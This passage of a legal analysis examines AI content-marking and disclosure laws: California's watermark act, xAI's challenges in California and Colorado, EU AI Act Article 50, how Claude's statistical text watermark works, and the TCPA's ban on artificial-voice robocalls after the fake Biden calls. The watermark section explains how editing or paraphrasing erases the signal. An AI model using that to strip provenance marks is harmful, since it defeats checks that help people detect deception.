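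Companies that must mark their systems' output must also offer a free detection tool. Anyone can submit a file and learn whether the company's system created or altered it, but the tool may not reveal personal information about the user. Each tool has to recognize only its own company's output, so two companies' tools might give different answers about the same file.

A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add marks, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled that ability. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

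AB 853 moved the act's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added later duties for other businesses. From 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must tell people when a file carries data about its origin, let them inspect that data, and not knowingly remove it. Sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the marks. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed a mark recording which device captured a picture. No one appears to have challenged the act under the First Amendment.

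### Is "made by AI" factual and uncontroversial?

A challenge would begin, as xAI's did, with whether the required disclosure is commercial speech. The mark labels the origin of something a company has just supplied, which favors California. But a customer who asks Grok for a picture already knows where it came from, so the mark mainly helps people who see the picture later, most of whom are not choosing an AI system. *Stolfi* and Bernal's ruling both relied on the information being useful to people in the market for a product. California would have to argue that a reliable record of origin makes the picture itself more valuable, for example to a newspaper deciding whether to buy it.

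If the mark is commercial speech, it has a good chance of surviving under *Zauderer* when a machine generated the entire image. The company knows that its system made the image, and it can say so without expressing an opinion about politics or risk. Under a broad reading of *NIFLA*, the mark could still fail simply because AI is a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit's decision on cell phone warnings supports the mark, because disclosing a program's name and a date does not make anyone take sides in a political dispute.

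People may still think less of a work because of the label. In experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that readers rated headlines as less accurate when researchers labeled them AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or humans had written them. An artist could fairly say that a neutral fact had hurt their work, but an unfavorable reaction does not by itself make a fact controversial. In the 2014 case, the D.C. Circuit upheld origin labels on meat even though some shoppers think less of meat from certain countries.

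Work made only partly with AI causes more trouble. Because the detection tool reports whether a system "created or altered" a file, it may give the same result for a news photograph from which AI removed a lamppost as for a picture of an event that never took place. The result would be true in both cases, but many people would take it to mean that the news photograph was fake. A mark that records which tool someone used and when is easier to defend than a judgment about the whole picture. AB 2655, the election law that Judge Mendez struck down, had required platforms to call some content "not authentic," which goes much further than naming the software.

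The act avoids the worst of this problem by leaving out text. Most of the new web pages that Ahrefs examined mixed human and AI writing, so a law that required labels on AI text would have to say how much AI help triggers the label. An author who drafts a chapter, asks a chatbot to tighten it and then rewrites half of the result cannot easily say whether the chapter is AI text. If the legislature required a label for any use of AI, most pages would carry one and readers would learn little from it. If it required a label only for substantial use, authors would have to judge what counts as substantial, and the state could punish them for judging wrong.

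### Labels on a user's own work

The First Amendment analysis depends heavily on whether the label is the company's statement about its product or the user's statement about a political or artistic work. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. Although the figure was factual and the fundraisers were paid, the Court applied its strictest test because it could not separate the required statement from the charitable appeal around it. A campaign video or a satirical song made with AI would have at least as strong a claim to that protection.

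*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) supports users for a different reason. Margaret McIntyre handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and Ohio fined her for leaving off her name. The justices held that an author may omit her identity, just as she may omit other content. The choice not to say how she made the leaflet seems to be protected in the same way. On this reasoning, a state could not easily require citizens to disclose that AI helped make their political cartoons, even if the disclosure was accurate.

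One footnote in *Riley* helps states. The Court suggested there that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. That short statement burdens an appeal less than a percentage that makes donors suspicious. A state might compare a "made with AI" label to that statement, but the fundraisers were asking for money, and a person posting a satirical video usually is not.

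California's drafters avoided most of these objections by making the visible label optional and requiring companies, not users, to add hidden marks. The act does not punish an ordinary user who removes a mark. It therefore imposes a much lighter burden than AB 2839's label requirement for election satire.

Two concerns remain for people who publish anonymously or make satire. The first is that the detection tool may not show who made a file, but the unique identifier might let a company match the file to an account under a court order. An anonymous political artist could reasonably fear this, and a state could reduce the risk by forbidding companies to keep the match. The second is that viewers will see the notice platforms must provide from 2027 alongside the joke, though the notice is the platform's message and not the satirist's. A small icon that opens a record of the file's origin would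 interfere less than a banner across the video. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's requirement that a health warning fill a fifth of certain soda advertisements, partly because a smaller warning might have been enough.

If a court applied *Central Hudson*, the act's main weakness would be its limited effectiveness. It does not cover small services, and people determined to deceive can use a tool that adds no marks. An unmarked recording may therefore be fake, but some viewers may wrongly assume it is real. California could answer that its law need not catch every fake, and that people benefit from identifying those that are marked. The burden on companies is also smaller than the one that troubled the Eleventh Circuit in Florida's case. Platforms there would have had to explain millions of individual decisions, whereas software can add marks automatically.

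### Colorado and the content of answers

In California, xAI argued that a disclosure law was an indirect way of changing what its models say, and its suit against Colorado makes that complaint directly. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, was the first state law of its kind against "algorithmic discrimination." It applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful differences in treatment or outcome between groups, and had to disclose information about the systems.

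xAI sued in April 2026, before the law's June 30 start date. Its complaint, which WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes, alleges that the law would force the company "to alter Grok" to fit a "highly politicized viewpoint." It objects that Colorado distinguished between discrimination the state disliked and discrimination it approved of. The law exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

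Much of what SB 24-205 covered was conduct. An employer who rejects women is still liable when software writes the rejections, and the Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A score that ranks job applicants is closer to a hiring decision than to commentary on one. xAI's argument is much stronger for Grok's answers to questions about race or affirmative action. A state that required those answers to reflect a particular view would be choosing the content of speech, and *Chiles* suggests that calling the requirement an antidiscrimination rule would not make it constitutional.

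SB 24-205 mostly left such conversations alone. It excluded chatbots that only inform people and answer their questions, provided the developer had a policy forbidding "discriminatory or harmful" content. The exclusion makes xAI's description of the law look exaggerated, but it also gives the company a better argument than the one about hiring tools. A developer could qualify only by adopting a rule about content, and a state ordinarily may not exempt anyone from regulation in exchange for a speech restriction that it could not impose directly.

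On April 24 the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side. It was the federal government's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had directed the department to set up a task force to challenge such laws. The department also backed xAI in the Minnesota nudification case.

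The government instead relied on the Equal Protection Clause. Its complaint alleges that Colorado violated the clause by "compelling and authorizing discrimination," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The government argues that Colorado required companies to guard against unintended differences between racial groups but allowed deliberate ones in the name of diversity. A court could accept this argument without deciding whether Grok's answers are speech, so a government victory might leave the First Amendment question unresolved.

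Colorado repealed SB 24-205 before it took effect and replaced it on May 14 with SB 26-189, which begins on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). A Trump administration proposal in July against ideological requirements in state AI laws still named the repealed law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). A federal rule requiring developers to keep certain ideas out of their models' answers would invite the same First Amendment objection that xAI raised against Colorado.

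In October the lawsuit was still pending and enforcement was on hold, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The attorney general had scheduled an October 26 hearing on rules to carry out the new act. Since the law that xAI originally challenged no longer exists, the company would have to show that the new one also forces it to change Grok's answers. If the new act only requires businesses to tell people when software helped make a decision about them, xAI would again be arguing about compelled disclosure, as it is in California.

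## The European Union's duty to mark AI content

The European Union's marking law covers text, which California's leaves out. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires companies to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, and requires some publishers of such material to label it. A European court would consider whether the burden these duties place on expression is proportionate to their purpose, without having to decide which tier of scrutiny applies.

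### Who must mark and who must label

Article 50 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider offers an AI system under its own name, as Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer uses one professionally, as a newspaper or an advertising agency might. Providers must put a detectable, machine-readable mark in their systems' output. They must also design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Deployers must add a label that people can see or hear to deepfakes and to AI-written or AI-altered text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

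The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the duty in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts. The guidelines exempt source code, very short outputs and messages that only machines read. Providers also need not mark standard edits, such as correcting grammar, removing red-eye or translating a text, but summaries and substantial rewrites need marks. Removing an object from a photograph requires a mark only if the removal changes the picture's meaning. This would exempt many of the lightly edited news photographs that California's detection tools might flag.

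People acting in a purely personal capacity have no duty to label, even if they post deepfakes on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. Platforms that only carry other people's posts are not deployers either, although a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest ones to reduce risks from deceptive content.

The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video resembling "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" that would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician can qualify, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone.

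A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so ambiguous works and works that both inform and entertain need the ordinary label.

AI-generated text, such as a summary in a newspaper, needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, so a spelling check is not enough. The exemption no longer applies if AI substantively rewrites the text after the review. A chatbot's news summary that only the user sees also needs no label, because nobody has published it.

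Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026. A July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers until December 2 to mark output from systems already on the market, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in June. It generally asks providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Signing it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, but companies still have a strong reason to sign. The Commission says regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies should explain how their own methods measure up and can expect more requests for information.

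### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next word a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey." A watermark replaces the ordinary random number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices fit it.

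Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In a simplified form of the method, the software draws two candidate words. A secret formula scores each candidate 0 or 1 based on the key, the previous four words and the candidate itself. The software picks the candidate with the higher score, or tosses a coin if they tie.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time, the software draws the same word twice, and that word has a 50 percent chance of scoring 1. The other half, it draws one of each, and there is a 75 percent chance that at least one scores 1. Overall, 62.5 percent of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text.

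The formula scores the two words differently after different sentences, so Claude favors whichever word scores 1 at that point and does not prefer "grey" in general. A reader without the key cannot see the pattern.

The detector recalculates every score and counts the ones. Over 200 choices like this, marked text should score about 125 and unmarked text about 100. Unmarked text would reach 125 only about once in 4,000 tries. Over 20 choices, marked text should score 12 or 13, but unmarked text scores 13 or more about 13 percent of the time, so the detector could not reliably tell them apart. Google's full method runs many comparisons for each word, which strengthens the signal. The signal is weaker in real sentences, where often only one word fits. In Anthropic's example, the word after Newton's *Principia* must be "Mathematica."

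Editing quickly weakens the signal. Each score depends on the four words before it, so replacing one word disturbs its own score and the next four. If an editor replaces every tenth word of the 200, half of the scores become random, and the expected total drops from 125 to about 113. Unmarked text scores that high about 4 percent of the time. The watermark in a longer text can survive the same editing, since 2,000 choices would still produce about 1,125 ones, far more than chance would produce. But if another model paraphrases the whole text, nearly every word changes and the pattern disappears.

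### Marking by Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 and applied it worldwide. The watermark has no visible label and cannot be turned off, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*. It does not identify the user. Anthropic has since extended it to older models, but some of them may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the wording is.

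Claude also attaches a signed record of origin to image files. Anyone can check this record with a free tool, but taking a screenshot removes it. The text detector is open only to approved users, such as regulators, news organizations, fact-checkers and researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. This is in tension with the Commission's view that people who may encounter marked content should be able to check it. Anthropic plans to widen access, but an open detector would also help people who want to remove the mark, since they could keep editing the text until the detector no longer found it.

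Google's SynthID system covers text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Before Anthropic adopted the text method, Google tested it on part of the traffic to its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Many Claude users objected anyway. *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026) describes a worry that the watermark would make the model choose worse words, including when it edits someone's own prose. Google's test is fairly good evidence against this for ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence about editing, where a writer may care which of two synonyms appears even if most readers do not.

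Masnick is more concerned about false accusations. A watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not how much, and Anthropic accepts that its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. An essay that a student wrote in Polish and had Claude translate would carry the same mark as an essay Claude wrote for the student. The Commission exempts translations, but Anthropic marks them because Claude chooses every word. Proofread text usually contains too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detectable.

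He also doubts that Anthropic had to apply the mark worldwide, since websites routinely restrict features by country. Anthropic says it has no lasting way to limit the mark by region. Location checks can show where someone generated a text but not where people will read it, so a paragraph generated in Ohio can end up on a French website. The First Amendment does not stop a private company from marking Americans' text.

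### How European law protects expression

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas." The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces it against the 46 countries that belong to the Convention. The EU itself has not joined, but Article 11 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights uses almost the same words and binds EU institutions. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg can strike down EU laws that violate it. Both texts expressly state the listener's right, which American judges had to infer in cases such as *Lamont*, which concerned communist mail.

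A government may restrict expression if the restriction meets three conditions. It must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to follow. It must pursue one of the legitimate aims listed in Article 10, which include public safety, preventing crime and protecting the reputation or rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society," which courts take to mean that it answers a pressing need and is proportionate. The Charter adds that a restriction may not destroy the essence of the right.

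International law uses a similar method. In a 2026 article for the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, Evelyn Mary Aswad argues that the global standard protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI output, and to share it as part of their own speech. Governments that restrict AI output would therefore have to meet the standard's conditions. She adds that companies offering general-purpose AI should respect the same right, as a responsibility rather than a treaty obligation. On her account, whether the machine or its maker is a speaker matters much less than it did in *Garcia*. Even if the right applies, a marking rule could still satisfy the conditions.

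Europe also often regulates machine output under other kinds of law. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) contrasts two cases about search engines. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), an American company sued after its ranking fell, and the court held that Google's rankings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. Figueroa attributes the decision to the Supreme Court, but it came from a federal trial court in Oklahoma, so other judges did not have to follow it.

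In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop showing old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. The Court of Justice held that Google was processing personal data and could have to remove such links, even if the newspaper had published the notices lawfully and kept them online. Figueroa concludes from the two decisions that law helps determine what a search result is, since the court in Oklahoma treated search results as an editor's opinion and the court in Luxembourg treated them as a use of personal data.

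American and European law differ less than they seem to. The Court of Justice has since said that judges must weigh the public's freedom of information when someone asks for a link to be removed. In the United States, Judge Davila found in August that ranking a personalized feed was not expressive. The main difference is where regulation starts. If a ranking is speech, an American state has to justify regulating it, whereas a European regulator can start with the duties of a company that handles data and consider expression when it weighs competing rights. Article 50 likewise starts with duties, which it places on the maker of a product that generates words and pictures.

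The amending regulation introduces a ban on AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images. Legislators acknowledged that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and explained why they considered it justified. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and exempts images made with consent. If a system was not built to make such images, its provider is responsible only when they are a foreseeable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Minnesota's nudification law has neither a consent exemption nor a safeguards defense. The EU regulation contains no similar free-expression analysis of the marking duty, so a court would have to do more of that analysis itself.

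### Testing the duty

A court would first need to find that marking interferes with expression. A mandatory label clearly does, but this is less clear for a watermark, which blocks no words and is invisible to readers. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights left open whether Article 10 includes a right to stay silent. However, a watermark may deter people from using a lawful writing tool because it leaves evidence that others could use against them, and that would probably be enough for a court to find interference.

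Article 50 is a published law, so most arguments about legality would concern its clarity. A publisher has to decide whether a topic is of "public interest" and whether a satire is "evidently" satirical, and can be fined for deciding wrongly. The Commission's answers do not bind a court, and it reads "existing" well beyond the word's ordinary meaning. An independent filmmaker could argue that the act gave no indication that an invented village might count as a deepfake. But European courts tolerate a fair amount of vagueness, especially when those affected can take legal advice. A challenge based on clarity is therefore more likely to limit the Commission's broadest readings than to defeat the whole article.

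The stated aims are to reduce deception, impersonation, manipulation and fraud, and to protect trust in information. Preventing fraud and protecting people from impersonation fit easily within Article 10's list of legitimate aims. "Trust" is not on the list, and a government could use it to justify controlling almost any disputed publication. The EU could invoke readers' right to receive information, but that right mainly stops governments from blocking what others are willing to share. It does not usually oblige a speaker to say more. The Charter gives the legislature more room because it also accepts general-interest objectives that the EU recognizes. Article 50 should pass this step, although preventing fraud is a weak reason to mark a fantasy novel.

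Proportionality is the hardest condition. It depends on whether the measure helps, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

Marking text may not help much, because a propagandist can paraphrase the output or use a model that adds no mark, while an honest writer who sees no reason to do either will leave the mark in. Ordinary readers also cannot yet check Claude's text. Masnick goes further and argues that deceptive deepfakes have not become much of a problem. That is a fair challenge to a law based on predictions, though fake recordings like the one in Slovakia show that the danger is real. A European court does not require a measure to catch every offender. Marks on images and recordings are also more useful than marks on text, because anyone can check some of them and platforms can read them automatically.

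The EU could have chosen a milder rule by leaving out text, as California did, or by requiring marks only on text that someone publishes. But a provider does not know whether a user will publish an answer, so it has to mark a poem for a birthday card as well as a leaflet. The EU could also have relied on the deployer's duty to label public-interest text, but that works only if deployers are honest, and a hidden mark provides some evidence against those who are not.

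The watermark does not itself burden the user or contain a name, and the European Commission says that providers should not process information about a text's creator in order to mark it. The harm comes from how other people use the mark. A teacher or employer may treat it as proof of cheating, and people who write in a second language or need help with writing are likely to face this more often. The exclusion for translations was meant to reduce this problem, so a court should ask whether the law leaves providers a practical way to apply it.

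The Court of Justice would probably still uphold the marking duty. It usually gives the EU legislature wide discretion over technical rules for business, and in *Philip Morris* (2016) it upheld health warnings that cover 65 percent of a cigarette pack. If the Court struck down the duty for text, the most likely reason would be evidence that marking led to frequent false accusations and uncovered few real deceptions.

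The labels that deployers must add raise a more serious problem for satire. Some satire depends on the audience being briefly unsure, and the lighter rule does not cover ambiguous work. The Strasbourg court strongly protects satire and political speech, so a satirist fined heavily over a deadpan video would have a good case, even if the general rule survived.

The Harris video, the mock advertisement that led to California's election law, also shows that the rule does not cover people who only repost AI content. If Christopher Kohls earned a regular income from such videos and showed them to Europeans, he would have to disclose the AI voice. Elon Musk, who reposted the video without its parody label to a far larger audience, would have no duty under Article 50 because he did not use the AI system to make it.

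The exemption for reviewed text may be hard for anonymous writers to use. According to the Commission, a publisher relying on it should give the identity and contact details of the person or office with editorial responsibility. A blogger who earns money from political posts, drafts them with AI and checks them carefully may therefore have to choose between labelling them and giving up some anonymity. The European Court of Human Rights has protected the anonymity of people who comment on news sites, although not absolutely. The Commission could remove most of this difficulty by accepting a pseudonym with a working address.

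### The likely American result

If Congress copied Article 50, the marks on images and recordings would have roughly the same prospects as California's. The text watermark would be more vulnerable. It could count as a company's factual disclosure about its own product, which would bring in the lenient *Zauderer* test. But people use chatbots to draft speeches, letters and articles that they publish as their own, and *Riley* and *McIntyre* protect speakers from having to add facts about themselves to their message. A judge who saw the user as the speaker could apply strict scrutiny, and the government would then struggle to explain why it needed to mark even harmless text, such as birthday poems, to catch a few propagandists, most of whom could remove the mark.

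American courts would probably strike down labeling requirements like the EU's. The rule for text on matters of public interest depends on the text's subject and covers political writing, which those courts protect most strongly. Judge Mendez struck down California's labeling requirement for election satire under strict scrutiny. The EU's requirement is less burdensome because satirists can make the label discreet, but it would still compel noncommercial speech.

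The exemption for reviewed text makes the European rule more proportionate by sparing publishers who check their work. In the United States, the same exemption would invite the objection that the government favors established newsrooms over lone writers, since a newsroom can easily document its review.

In its order against xAI, the Hamburg court weighed the company's expression against another party's rights. This balancing makes European results harder to predict in borderline cases, but it also spares courts from choosing a test that nearly decides the outcome. An American speaker knows that a law requiring a label on political satire is probably invalid, while a European satirist has to argue about the size of the label, the audience and the fine.

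xAI and Kohls challenged California's laws before the state had enforced them. A challenge to Article 50 will probably begin in a national court, after a regulator has acted against someone, because the two-month deadline for challenging the AI Act directly in the EU courts passed in 2024, and few private parties could have met the strict standing rules anyway. The national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice. No ruling on Article 50 appears to exist yet, and a European publisher may have to comply for years before getting one. But if the Court of Justice found a provision invalid, courts throughout the EU would stop applying it, whereas the order Kohls won in California protects only the people who sued.

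## AI-voice robocalls and the right not to listen

A label tells people that a machine made what they are hearing, but they still have to hear it. American law goes further for phone calls. Since 1991, a federal statute has generally barred callers from playing an artificial or recorded voice to people who have not agreed to it, whether the message is true or false. The best-known AI call so far, a fake message from Joe Biden to New Hampshire voters, broke this rule and several others.

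### The New Hampshire calls

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the voice told them. Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how he arranged them. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey," a favorite word of Biden's. A street magician he knew turned the script into a recording with software from the company ElevenLabs. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. A calling company, Voice Broadcasting, then placed 9,581 calls, so the fake voice cost less than two cents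 per call.

Kramer also had the company display a false caller ID. He chose the cellphone number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a Biden write-in campaign. He told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local number. Voters who called back to get off the list reached Sullivan during her dinner.

Kramer says he wanted to alert the public to the dangers of AI. But according to the magician, Kramer told him that nobody could trace the calls, and he admitted his role only after the magician had gone to the press.

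### Acquittal, fine and lawsuit

New Hampshire first brought 26 charges, half for voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024). In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of the 22 that went to trial. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the defense called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. The defense also argued that the message never named Biden and that he was not a declared candidate there.

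The FCC had already fined Kramer $6 million. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it because his conduct was deliberate and harmful. The offense was falsifying the caller ID, which a 2009 law forbids when the caller means to defraud or cause harm. The AI voice was only one of the reasons for increasing the fine. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for Voice Broadcasting's affiliate, settled with the FCC for $1 million. Kramer refuses to pay, and the FCC would need the Justice Department to sue him to collect.

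The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the calls also sued Kramer and the companies. All three voters had recognized the fake and voted anyway, so the calling companies argued that nobody had suffered an injury. In March 2025, Judge Steven McAuliffe ruled that the intrusion was enough of an injury for the claims under telephone law, because the calls had reached the voters at home around dinnertime, without their consent, and had given them no working way to opt out of further calls. Those claims treat the call itself as the wrong, so it matters much less whether anyone relied on the falsehood than it did in the California and Minnesota election cases.

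The companies settled, and the voters won by default against Kramer because he never appeared in court. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter. That is $500 under federal telephone law plus $2,000 under two state laws on political calls, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. On November 21, 2025, a judge ordered him to pay and barred him from similar conduct nationwide. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer said he would not pay the voters either.

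The decision is a weak precedent, although a lawyer for the League called it "critical." A court deciding a default judgment accepts the plaintiffs' factual claims and hears no argument from the other side. The case also did not test any of these laws against the First Amendment.

### The ban on artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) forbids calls to cellphones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice," except in emergencies or with the recipient's prior express consent. It sets a similar rule for home landlines but lets the FCC make exceptions. One exception lets political groups and other noncommercial callers place up to three such calls to a home in 30 days if each call includes an automated way to opt out. A person who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was knowing or willful. If each of Kramer's calls had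 led to a successful suit, he could have owed more than $14 million.

The three New Hampshire voters got the call on landlines, so the companies claimed the exception for political calls. Judge McAuliffe did not have to decide whether a fake Biden message qualified, because the opt-out instructions sent people to Sullivan's own phone.

On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC issued *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling that the TCPA's limits on artificial voices "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices." The limits apply even if a live agent controls the voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

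The ban covered Kramer's message even without the ruling, because a recording is "prerecorded" whatever software made it. The ruling matters more for AI that holds a conversation. Such a system generates its replies during the call, so nothing is prerecorded, and the ban applies only if the voice is "artificial."

### After *McLaughlin*

Seven federal appeals courts had held that trial judges must accept the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) explains. The Supreme Court rejected that view 6–3 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over unwanted faxes. Trial judges must now interpret the statute themselves while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect," according to SCOTUSblog's summary.

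The 2024 ruling is therefore still in place, but a judge may disagree with it. The New Hampshire court's report, written four months after *McLaughlin*, found that Kramer had violated the TCPA but did not cite the 2024 ruling. No appeals court appears to have decided independently whether an AI voice is "artificial."

The FCC's reading should usually win, because a synthesized voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word and the statute makes no exception for voices that converse well. A company using conversational AI could argue that Congress had cruder machines in mind, since a Senate committee complained in 1991 that automated calls could interact with people only in "preprogrammed ways," which is no longer true. But the committee also objected that automated calls spare the caller from feeling the frustration of the person who answers, and that objection applies to AI calls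 too.

Later in 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose at the start of a call that they are using an AI-generated voice. After Donald Trump won the presidency that November, the agency began to favor looser rules, and it has since considered letting political groups make AI calls without consent.

### Unwilling listeners

The TCPA builds on cases about older kinds of unwanted speech. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld a Trenton, New Jersey, ordinance against sound trucks that made "loud and raucous" noise. Charles Kovacs had used one to comment on a labor dispute. Justice Stanley Reed reasoned that a pedestrian can decline a pamphlet, but a person at home is "practically helpless" to escape a loudspeaker. Five justices agreed on the result, but Reed's opinion did not have a majority. A year earlier, in *Saia v. New York*, the Court had struck down an ordinance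 because it let a police chief decide who could use a loudspeaker.

The justices have also insisted that the choice to refuse belongs to the listener. In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the Court struck down an Ohio city's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets because the city was deciding for every household, including those that would have welcomed the visitor. The city could instead punish people who visited a home after the owner had told them to stay away.

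Congress took that approach with mail. Under a 1967 law, people who received an advertisement they considered sexually provocative could order the sender to stop mailing them anything. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court unanimously upheld the law, ruling that a mailer's right to communicate ends at the mailbox of an "unreceptive addressee." Householders could object to any advertisement, even a dry goods catalog, and no official judged whether its content was indecent.

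The TCPA is stricter than the law in *Rowan* because it presumes people refuse calls until they consent. The Court struck down a similar presumption in *Lamont*, the communist mail case. But the law in *Lamont* singled out one political message and made readers identify themselves to the government. The TCPA applies whatever the call is about, and people give their consent to the caller. Mail can also wait to be opened, while a ringing phone interrupts at once.

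The number of possible callers is another reason to presume refusal. If a voter can opt out only after a group's first call, and 100 political groups have her number, she may have to refuse 100 times. This mattered less when campaigns had to hire people to make their calls.

### The exception in *Barr*

In 2015 Congress amended the ban on robocalls to cellphones to exempt calls made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The American Association of Political Consultants, whose members wanted to make robocalls to cellphones about candidates and issues, argued that the exception made the whole ban content-based and therefore invalid. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six justices agreed that the exception violated the First Amendment because it favored speech about debts over speech about politics. But seven agreed that the remedy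 was to remove the exception and keep the ban, so the consultants still could not make the calls.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's lead opinion noted that the federal government received 3.7 million complaints about robocalls in 2019. States have struggled to provide comparable evidence that political deepfakes are a real problem. The Court did not have to decide whether the ban would be constitutional if it had never included the exception, but the Ninth Circuit had upheld the ban in earlier cases as a content-neutral limit on how people speak.

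State robocall laws have fared worse in court when they singled out political calls. The Fourth Circuit struck down South Carolina's law in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit struck down Montana's in 2019. Both laws restricted automated calls about certain subjects, including political campaigns, but not others.

Because the TCPA is content-neutral, it is easier to defend but poorly suited to preventing deception. It would also have barred the real Biden from sending a recorded message to voters' cellphones without their consent. If voters had consented, the act's ban on artificial voices would not stop a fake Biden, though other laws might.

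The FCC is considering a request from Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, to add an exception that would let political callers use recorded or AI voices on cellphones without prior consent. The proposal includes call limits and a way to opt out, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The group argues that the current rules dampen free speech. It also says the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, Swenson (2026) reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*.

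Opponents include Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose elections director told Swenson that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, a National Consumer Law Center statement, Rouzer (2026) warned of more unwanted calls and of deepfakes that imitate familiar voices. The request was still pending on October 20, two weeks before the election.

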